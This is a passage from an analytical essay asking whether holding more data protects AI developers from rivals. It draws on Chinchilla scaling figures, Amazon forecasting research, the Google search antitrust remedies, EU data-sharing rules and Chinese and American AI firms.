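Quality is a more serious obstacle. Filtering and expert demonstrations can raise data to about the level of the best human work, but to go further, AI systems would have to create better examples than any that exist. The essay also concedes that much of what forecasters count as algorithmic progress may come from better data, in which case forecasts based on the past trend may overestimate how fast progress will be. Coverage is also a problem. Today's models understand the transformer because people have written a huge number of tutorials, discussions and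 programs about it, while a technique that an AI invents would start with none.

Forethought expects these obstacles to slow the explosion without stopping it from accelerating. Suppose one step would have taken four months and the next one month. If the lack of human data makes each take 50 percent longer, they take six months and six weeks, and the second is still much shorter. Forethought would be surprised if the whole phase took more than twice as long.

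The conclusion depends on the delay being about the same at each step. If good data becomes harder to make the further AI moves beyond human ability, the second step could be delayed much more than the first. If it took six times its original length, it would take as long as the first, and progress would no longer accelerate. Forethought is optimistic because people can often set a problem and check the answer even when they could not solve it themselves. This works well for proofs and programs, but less reliably for judgements such as which research project deserves a year of work. A reader of Forethought's newsletter raised the related objection that keeping up good research judgement in a fast-changing field may require learning from a few examples as well as people do, and that the explosion might not start until AI can do that.

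In the third phase, AI learns the rest of the economy's jobs, and the main shortage is data covering those jobs. Current language models learn from 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person ever processes, so at today's efficiency, collecting enough records of people's work could take decades. Forethought expects the second phase to produce learning methods at least as efficient as a human's. If 1,000 people in an occupation then recorded their work for four months, an AI could learn from over 300 years of experience. On this view, AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year. Forethought is less certain that companies would share the recordings, because many rely on such data to keep competitors away.

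## Whether holding more data protects a developer from its rivals

The fourth premise is that quality and talent separate competitors more than data volume does, and that a large store of data is not hard for rivals to match. Companies that guard their data assume that it is. The Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of how much a lead in volume helps. Its data term falls as D^-0.28, where D is the number of training tokens, so a tenfold increase in data cuts the term by a little under half. The table starts from Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens and adds the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues.

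| Training tokens | Data term, original constants | Data term, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| 14 trillion | 0.086 | 0.032 |
| 140 trillion | 0.045 | 0.014 |

Suppose two developers train models of the same size, one on 14 trillion tokens and the other on 1.4 trillion. Under the original constants, the larger dataset lowers the loss by 0.078, so the better model gives the right next token about 8 percent more probability on average. If both developers have ten times as much data, 140 trillion and 14 trillion tokens, the ratio between them is the same but the gap in loss falls by about half, to 0.041, or about 4 percent more probability.

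The developer with less data could try to catch up by building a larger model, but how much larger depends heavily on the choice of constants. To match a rival that trains a model of Chinchilla's size on 14 trillion tokens, a developer with 1.4 trillion would need a model more than 2,000 times as large under the original constants, which is out of reach. Under the corrected constants, it would need one about 8.5 times as large. Training that model would take slightly less compute than training the rival's on ten times the data, although the larger model would cost more to run.

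Small gaps can still decide which developer gets the customers. Suppose one model gets 99 percent of the steps in a task right and its rival gets 98 percent. If a single mistake ruins the result, the better model completes 37 percent of 100-step tasks, and its rival completes 13 percent. An average can also hide a large gap on particular subjects. Two models may be equally good at everyday questions while one of them fails on most questions about an obscure tax rule, and an accountant would care only about the tax rule.

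### Longer histories at Amazon

Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, used Amazon's retail sales data to measure how the accuracy of the company's demand forecasts changed with the number of products (N) and the number of periods a product had been on sale (T). In theory, the relative error should shrink in proportion to 1/√N + 1/√T, so halving either term takes four times as many products or periods.

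Forecasts improved with longer histories, but adding products had essentially no effect, probably because sales of garden hoses are little help in predicting demand for toasters.

A shop with a tenth of Amazon's range would therefore have almost equally accurate forecasts for the products it does sell. A new shop is at a disadvantage because it can't buy past years of its own sales, but the disadvantage shrinks over time. If the theoretical rate holds, a shop with two years of records has 2.2 times as much history-related error as one with ten years. Eight years later, when the two have ten and 18 years of records, the newer shop has 1.3 times as much. Old sales also become less relevant as tastes change, which further helps the newcomer.

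This is one task at one company, and the finding that size brings little benefit suits a company that regulators consider too large. The finding also concerns accuracy rather than profit, and a tiny improvement in forecasts could save Amazon a great deal of money because it holds so much stock. Still, Lee and Triolo based their case on this kind of commercial record, and the breadth of Amazon's records did not improve the forecasts.

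### Why rare searches favour the largest engine

The case that having more data protects a developer is much stronger in web search. In 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in that market, and the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) sets out his remedies. Google received nine times as many queries as all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. One of its main ranking systems, Navboost, uses 13 months of records of users' searches and clicks. Microsoft's Bing would need more than 17.5 years to collect as much.

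This lead hardly matters for a common query. Suppose people search for the same phrase 10 million times, nine million on Google and one million on a rival, and 60 percent of the searches on each lead to a click on the best link. Google can estimate that share to within about 0.02 percentage points and the rival to within about 0.05, so both know which link is best.

Now suppose people search for the opening hours of a village museum only 100 times, with 90 searches on Google and 10 on the rival. The typical error is about 5 percentage points for Google and 15 for the rival. With so few clicks, the rival can't reliably tell a link that suits 60 percent of people from one that suits 45 percent.

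Rare searches make up about a third of all searches and 90 percent of distinct phrases, according to a Google document cited in the court's opinion. A study of Bing's records found that more than 38.7 percent of its searches over a year were for phrases that users had entered fewer than 100 times. Nick Turley of OpenAI estimated that a bit more than half of what people want from ChatGPT depends on rare queries. Searches about local places are usually rare, and searches about recent events raise a similar problem because the right answer changes. For example, someone who types "us open" probably wants golf in June and tennis in September.

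An expert witness compared 3.7 million distinct phrases that people entered on Google or Bing in one week. Of these, 93 percent appeared only on Google and 4.8 percent only on Bing. These figures somewhat exaggerate Google's advantage, because many of the phrases may never occur again, and a record of a search that nobody repeats is useful only if the engine can learn from it about similar searches.

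The quality of search results is also consistent with an advantage from holding more data. According to a 2021 study by Apple, Google returned more relevant results than Bing in all but one of the places where people start a search, and its lead was particularly strong for rare queries. Advantages other than user records could also explain this lead. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, estimates that Google's index of web pages is at least ten times as large as its nearest rival's, and Google also has far more advertising revenue to spend on engineers. The effects of these advantages are hard to separate because Google uses its query records to decide which pages to index.

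### A hundredth of the data

The same court record also contains evidence for the other side. Navboost is essentially a large table that records which results people clicked for each query, so it is of little use for a query that isn't in it. A later Google system, RankEmbed, is a neural network that learns the meaning of queries and pages, so it can match a query to a useful page even if they share few words.

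Google trained RankEmbed on a hundredth of the data that earlier ranking models had used, and it gave better results. A Google search executive testified that a later version helped particularly with rare queries, where understanding language matters most. If the earlier models used as much data as Navboost, RankEmbed's training data was about as much as Bing collects in two months. On this evidence, Bing's problem was at least partly that it lacked a comparable model, rather than clicks.

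RankEmbed's training data also included scores that paid human raters had given to search results. Skill and quality partly replaced volume here, even in the part of the market where volume should matter most. But Google still collected and stored the larger records at considerable expense, and Mehta found that they were worth more to the company than they cost. He also treated the RankEmbed data as a source of Google's lead and ordered the company to share it.

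### Do search records make better chatbots?

A Google witness testified that the company considered pretraining its Gemini language models on records of search queries and clicks but did not find the benefit worth the cost. Witnesses from Microsoft and OpenAI testified that their companies did not use such records in pretraining either. Google did later use some search data to adapt a model for the AI-written summaries in its search results, but the government never established how much data it used or how important that data was.

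Mehta concluded that nobody had shown Google's lead in search made its chatbots better. Its Gemini app had no distinct advantage over rivals in factual accuracy or on other technical tests. He therefore refused to make Google share the data it uses to train its Gemini models.

The European Commission reached a different view in July 2026, when it decided how Google must share search data under the EU's Digital Markets Act. According to PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries*, the Commission accepts that ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's chatbot have innovative language models. But it holds that Google's chatbots are better at finding and retrieving web content because of data from Google Search.

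Both findings can be true. When a chatbot answers a question about current events, a search system retrieves web pages and a language model writes an answer from them. Click records can improve the retrieval without making the model better at reasoning or programming. The American ruling also depended on what the government proved at a 2025 hearing, and a failure to prove that the data has an effect does not show that it has none.

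### Orders to share

If user records protect Google, forcing it to share them should help its rivals. Under the American ruling, Google must give qualifying competitors parts of its search index once and some of its user records at least twice. It does not have to share its ranking models, its advertising data or its database of facts about people and places. Gabriel Weinberg, who heads the search engine DuckDuckGo and would benefit from the order, testified that the user records could speed up his company's work by years.

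Google objected that a competitor could use the records to train a language model that imitates its rankings. Mehta considered this overstated. Competitors would still have to build the technology to use the data, and Google's own expert conceded that reproducing all the parts of its search system would be "a long slog".

The final judgment followed in December 2025, as Sharma (2026) recounts in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work Even if Company Stays on Top*. In the accompanying *Memorandum Opinion*, Mehta began by observing that the devil is in the details. By May 2026 the two sides were disputing a technical committee that the judgment had set up. An order by the US District Court for the District of Columbia (2026) lists the committee's responsibilities, which include helping to decide how often Google hands over user records and which companies qualify to receive them.

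That month Mehta also refused to suspend data sharing while Google appealed, partly because he expected delays before Google shared any data, according to Hoodline's *D.C. Judge Keeps Heat on Google Over Search Data Sharing* (2026). In the autumn, Google complained that the enforcers' latest proposals went beyond the ruling, as Law360 reported in *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

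The government thinks the remedies are too mild. Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) reports that the Justice Department and a group of states appealed in February. In July they asked the appeals court to overturn the decision that lets Google keep sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides have asked the court to hear arguments as soon as December 9, 2026. It may therefore take years to learn how much the shared records help a competitor.

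Europe has a longer record of data sharing, but the shared data lacks rare queries. Google began offering a dataset there in March 2024. To protect privacy, it included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had entered exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. It also withheld the figures for any result that too few people had seen. Together these rules removed 90 to 100 percent of distinct queries and 30 to 40 percent of all searches.

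A complete quarterly dataset had about 30 billion rows and cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million, depending on the buyer's revenue. Only one company took out a licence, and it bought a small sample.

The missing queries were probably a major reason, since an engine with even a modest number of users already has enough data on common searches such as the weather. The data on offer was also four and a half months old on average, gave no location more precise than a country, and came with a three-year limit on access. The Commission's decision requires fresher and more detailed data at a price based on Google's costs. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* confirms that the decision also opens the programme to chatbots with search functions.

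### How the feedback loop works, and how it breaks

Google's lead in search is the standard example of a data feedback loop. People's use of a product produces data, which the company uses to improve it. The better product attracts more users, who produce more data. A Google document quoted in the court's opinion describes learning from users as perhaps "the central way that web ranking has improved for 15 years".

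Whether such a loop keeps widening a company's lead over its competitors depends on how strong each step is. Suppose a company gains 10 percent more users and therefore 10 percent more data. At the Chinchilla exponent, its data term falls by about 2.6 percent. If each 1 percent reduction in error brings in 1 percent more users, the company gains another 2.6 percent in users, then 0.7 percent in the next round, and very little after that. The total gain, including the first 10 percent, is about 14 percent.

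For the loop to keep accelerating, each 1 percent reduction in error would have to attract more than 3.6 percent more users. If error falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the data, as in the theory behind the Amazon study, the threshold is 2 percent. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that a loop can exist without giving a company a decisive lead.

The loop also fails if the data does not show whether the product helped the user. A search click is a fairly clear signal, because the user has picked one link out of ten. A chatbot conversation is harder to interpret, because someone who stops writing may have got the answer they needed or may have given up. Even when the signal is clear, privacy law or contracts with business customers may prohibit the company from training on user records.

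Users do not always respond to quality. Google paid billions of dollars for contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers, and about half of all American searches reached it through those contracts. Google therefore bought some of its data volume rather than earning all of it with better results. A rival with a slightly better engine would not have received those searches.

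### The Chinese companies with the most records

Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent had enormous stores of search, shopping and social data, the kind considered valuable in the 2017 forecast. Leiphone's September 2026 report on Chinese pretraining found that this data did little to help the large companies with general language models, and that newcomers without it moved ahead.

Because Leiphone's main sources are pseudonymous, readers cannot check how much they saw or whether they held grudges against former employers. But its central claim is plausible, because a record that a customer bought size 42 running shoes contains almost nothing about grammar, chemistry or programming. The sworn testimony about Gemini also supports the claim, because Google had a far larger store of search records and decided that they were not worth pretraining on.

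DeepSeek was a newcomer with no shopping site, messaging app or search engine. Its developers built their first bilingual dataset of about 2 trillion tokens by removing duplicates, filtering and adjusting the mixture. Li, Feng and Huang (2025), in *Breaking through “data bottleneck” of AI large models*, report that the dataset grew to 8.1 trillion tokens for the second version and 14.8 trillion for the third, which also had a higher share of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek needed a lot of data but could get it without hundreds of millions of customers. It also grew out of a hedge fund that already had AI chips and skilled programmers, so its success is not evidence that data quality alone is enough.

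Meituan, which delivers many of the meals that Lee and Triolo counted, now trains its own general models. It still had to generate difficult problems for its AI agents because its very large archive of restaurant orders evidently did not supply them.

Leiphone reports that companies now want records of long tasks carried out by agents. Such a record might include a request to repair a program, every file the agent opened, each command it ran, the error messages, the changes of plan and the final test. A shopping history contains no comparable chain of decisions, so the large companies' old data does little to meet this demand. These companies could collect new records if enough people used their agents.

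### ByteDance's new department

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, appears to have concluded that data needs its own department. 36Kr's *继Seed、Flow后，字节又成立一个AI一级部门，直指「数据」* describes a new top-level unit for "AI data and safety" that buys, generates, cleans and tests data for all the company's models. It combines several older teams, including one of about 100 people that had bought and checked data for model training. The merger began in early June 2026, and when the news came out two months later, the company was still sorting out overlapping jobs.

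The report relies on unnamed sources, and ByteDance had not replied to a request for confirmation when 36Kr published it. Other outlets added little independent support. Ifeng repeated 36Kr's account, and TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026) kept the word "reportedly" in its headline. In October, Caixin's *字节跳动单独设立大模型安全部门 把控智能体风险* (2026) quoted the company's reasons for setting up a separate model-safety department. That department deals with the behaviour of AI agents and risks such as biological weapons, so its existence doesn't confirm the report about data.

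If 36Kr's figures are right, ByteDance employs many people to improve its data. More than a thousand evaluate data for its video model, Seedance, and more than ten data staff often support each of the model's algorithm engineers. Leading video start-ups consider a few dozen evaluators a large team. At the start of 2026, ByteDance's data budget for programming models and models that simulate the physical world was over $10 million, and managers could ask for more at any time.

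Several people in the industry called the success of Seedance 2.0 a victory of data, which could refer to the quantity or the quality of the data. ByteDance has one of the world's largest video collections and a thousand evaluators, and 36Kr's account does not separate their effects. A start-up might hire as many evaluators if it could raise the money, but it couldn't easily obtain a comparable collection of videos.

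### The state as a supplier

The Chinese researchers Li, Feng and Huang write in the bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences that China's text collections are inadequate in both quantity and quality. They cite an estimate that there is about eight times as much English text and data as Chinese. Good Chinese text is hard to obtain in bulk from public sources. Companies prefer to collect data for their own use because its ownership is often unclear and publishing it could create legal trouble.

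The Chinese government's "Data Elements ×" action plan for 2024 to 2026, issued by the National Data Bureau and other agencies, calls for high-quality text collections and basic scientific datasets to support the training of large models. Li, Feng and Huang want to go further and create a national platform. A central office would keep a catalogue and set standards, while regional centres would store, clean and label the data. They suggest four possible operators, from the National Data Bureau to the state telecommunications companies. The proposal is better evidence of what these three academics think is missing than of what the state has achieved.

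A public supply of good data would help every Chinese developer that could use it, so it would give none of them much advantage over the others. It might help them against foreign competitors, but mainly in Chinese-language tasks and in subjects for which the state has unusual records. For most other purposes, Chinese developers already train on English text, and American developers can train on Chinese text, so the language gap does not lead directly to a gap between the two countries' companies.

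### The 2017 forecast after nine years

Lee and Triolo expected China's data to outweigh its deficits in talent and hardware. In late 2026 the strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. China has done very well compared with every country except the United States, but its supposedly "insurmountable" advantage in data has not put it in the lead.

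This does not prove the data was useless. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and a defender of the forecast could argue that China would lead if its developers had the same compute. Differences in talent could also explain part of the gap. Comparing two countries cannot separate these causes, because the countries differ in all of them.

Comparing companies within one country is more informative, since they face the same export rules and recruit from many of the same universities. In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic began with no consumer data, while Google and Meta had billions of users. Google is now among the leaders alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, but Meta is not, which suggests that the volume of user data did not decide the outcome. The comparison of Chinese companies that Leiphone reports shows the same pattern.

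Other inputs probably explain much of the newcomers' success. OpenAI and Anthropic raised enormous sums for compute, and both recruited experienced researchers from older laboratories. These comparisons are strong evidence that a large store of user records is neither necessary nor sufficient for building the best general models. They are much weaker evidence of how much compute, talent and well-chosen data each contributed.

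The forecast is more accurate for internet services that learn from their own customers, which Lee and Triolo mostly had in mind. Google's lead in user records has helped its search engine keep around 90 percent of the worldwide market, although contracts and better engineering also contributed. The mistake was to treat an advantage in predicting what customers will click or buy as an advantage in AI generally.

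### Can rivals copy quality and talent?

Better data does not necessarily protect a developer more than a larger volume of data, even if volume gives little protection. The projects behind DCLM, *FineWeb-Edu* and Nemotron-CC published their methods, which any competent developer can use. Suppliers such as Mercor sell expert-made data to several developers. Researchers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. The Leiphone source who said there were few secret recipes was describing work that a determined rival could imitate.

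Skill can still protect a company that keeps improving its tools. Goldman and Grossman (2026), in *From Data to Victory*, an article on military uses of data, give the example of Google's early software for storing and processing data across many machines. Competitors had nothing equivalent until an open-source version called Hadoop appeared, but Google kept its lead because its engineers had already moved on to the next generation of tools.

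The article also argues that careful work on data lets small, specialised models match or beat the largest ones within a narrow field. Its example, from 2026, is that smaller models found some of the same software vulnerabilities as Anthropic's Mythos. The example doesn't show how many they missed, and a flaw is easier to find once another model has shown that it exists. But many businesses need only one narrow task done well, and a developer's lead in general data may not matter to them.

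Developers can also get some of the benefit of a rival's data through distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. According to 36Kr, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would "resolutely" not do this, and its chief executive added that it would accept being behind in the short term. These statements imply that distillation is a real shortcut. It works better for catching up than for taking the lead, because the answers come from a model the rival already has.

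### Data that rivals cannot get

The best remaining case for volume concerns data that only one developer may use. Such data can give a developer a lasting advantage, unlike public web text, which all the leading developers can download. But the size of a private archive is a poor guide to its value. If a developer with 30 trillion tokens buys exclusive rights to another 300 billion, its data term falls by only about 0.3 percent. But if that archive contains most of the world's records of failed chemical experiments, the developer may have the only model that can warn chemists against repeating them.

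Militaries are in a similar position. Goldman and Grossman call the lack of large amounts of high-quality data a fundamental limitation in specialised fields such as warfighting. A supplier with access to an armed force's records would have material that web crawling and filtering could not replace.

Access to the web is also becoming less equal. The European Commission found that many large websites admit only a handful of crawlers, to save bandwidth, but that nearly all admit Google's because they need to appear in its search results. PPC Land lists this among the reasons for the decision on data sharing. The American court heard evidence of the same problem but considered the evidence weak, and a Google executive testified that publishers did not often block other companies' crawlers. If more sites block them, a developer's legal right to collect data will matter more than its ability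 to clean it.

Records of people working with AI agents may become the most valuable private data. They cover the long tasks that developers now want to train on, and in programming they often show whether the work succeeded, because they record whether the code passed its tests or the user accepted it. They are therefore a much stronger training signal than ordinary chats. At Huxiu's price of about $1,500 for one commissioned recording of a work task, a rival would pay about $150 million for 100,000 of them, while a company with a popular agent can collect that many as a by-product.

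Most of those records would be less useful than a commissioned one. Users give vague instructions, abandon tasks and accept poor work, and many business customers will not allow a developer to train on their files. The developer still has to select the useful sessions. But a developer with ten times as many permitted sessions will have more examples of rare failures to choose from, just as Google has more searches for the village museum. Excellent filters would be of little use to a rival with few users, because it would have few sessions to select from.
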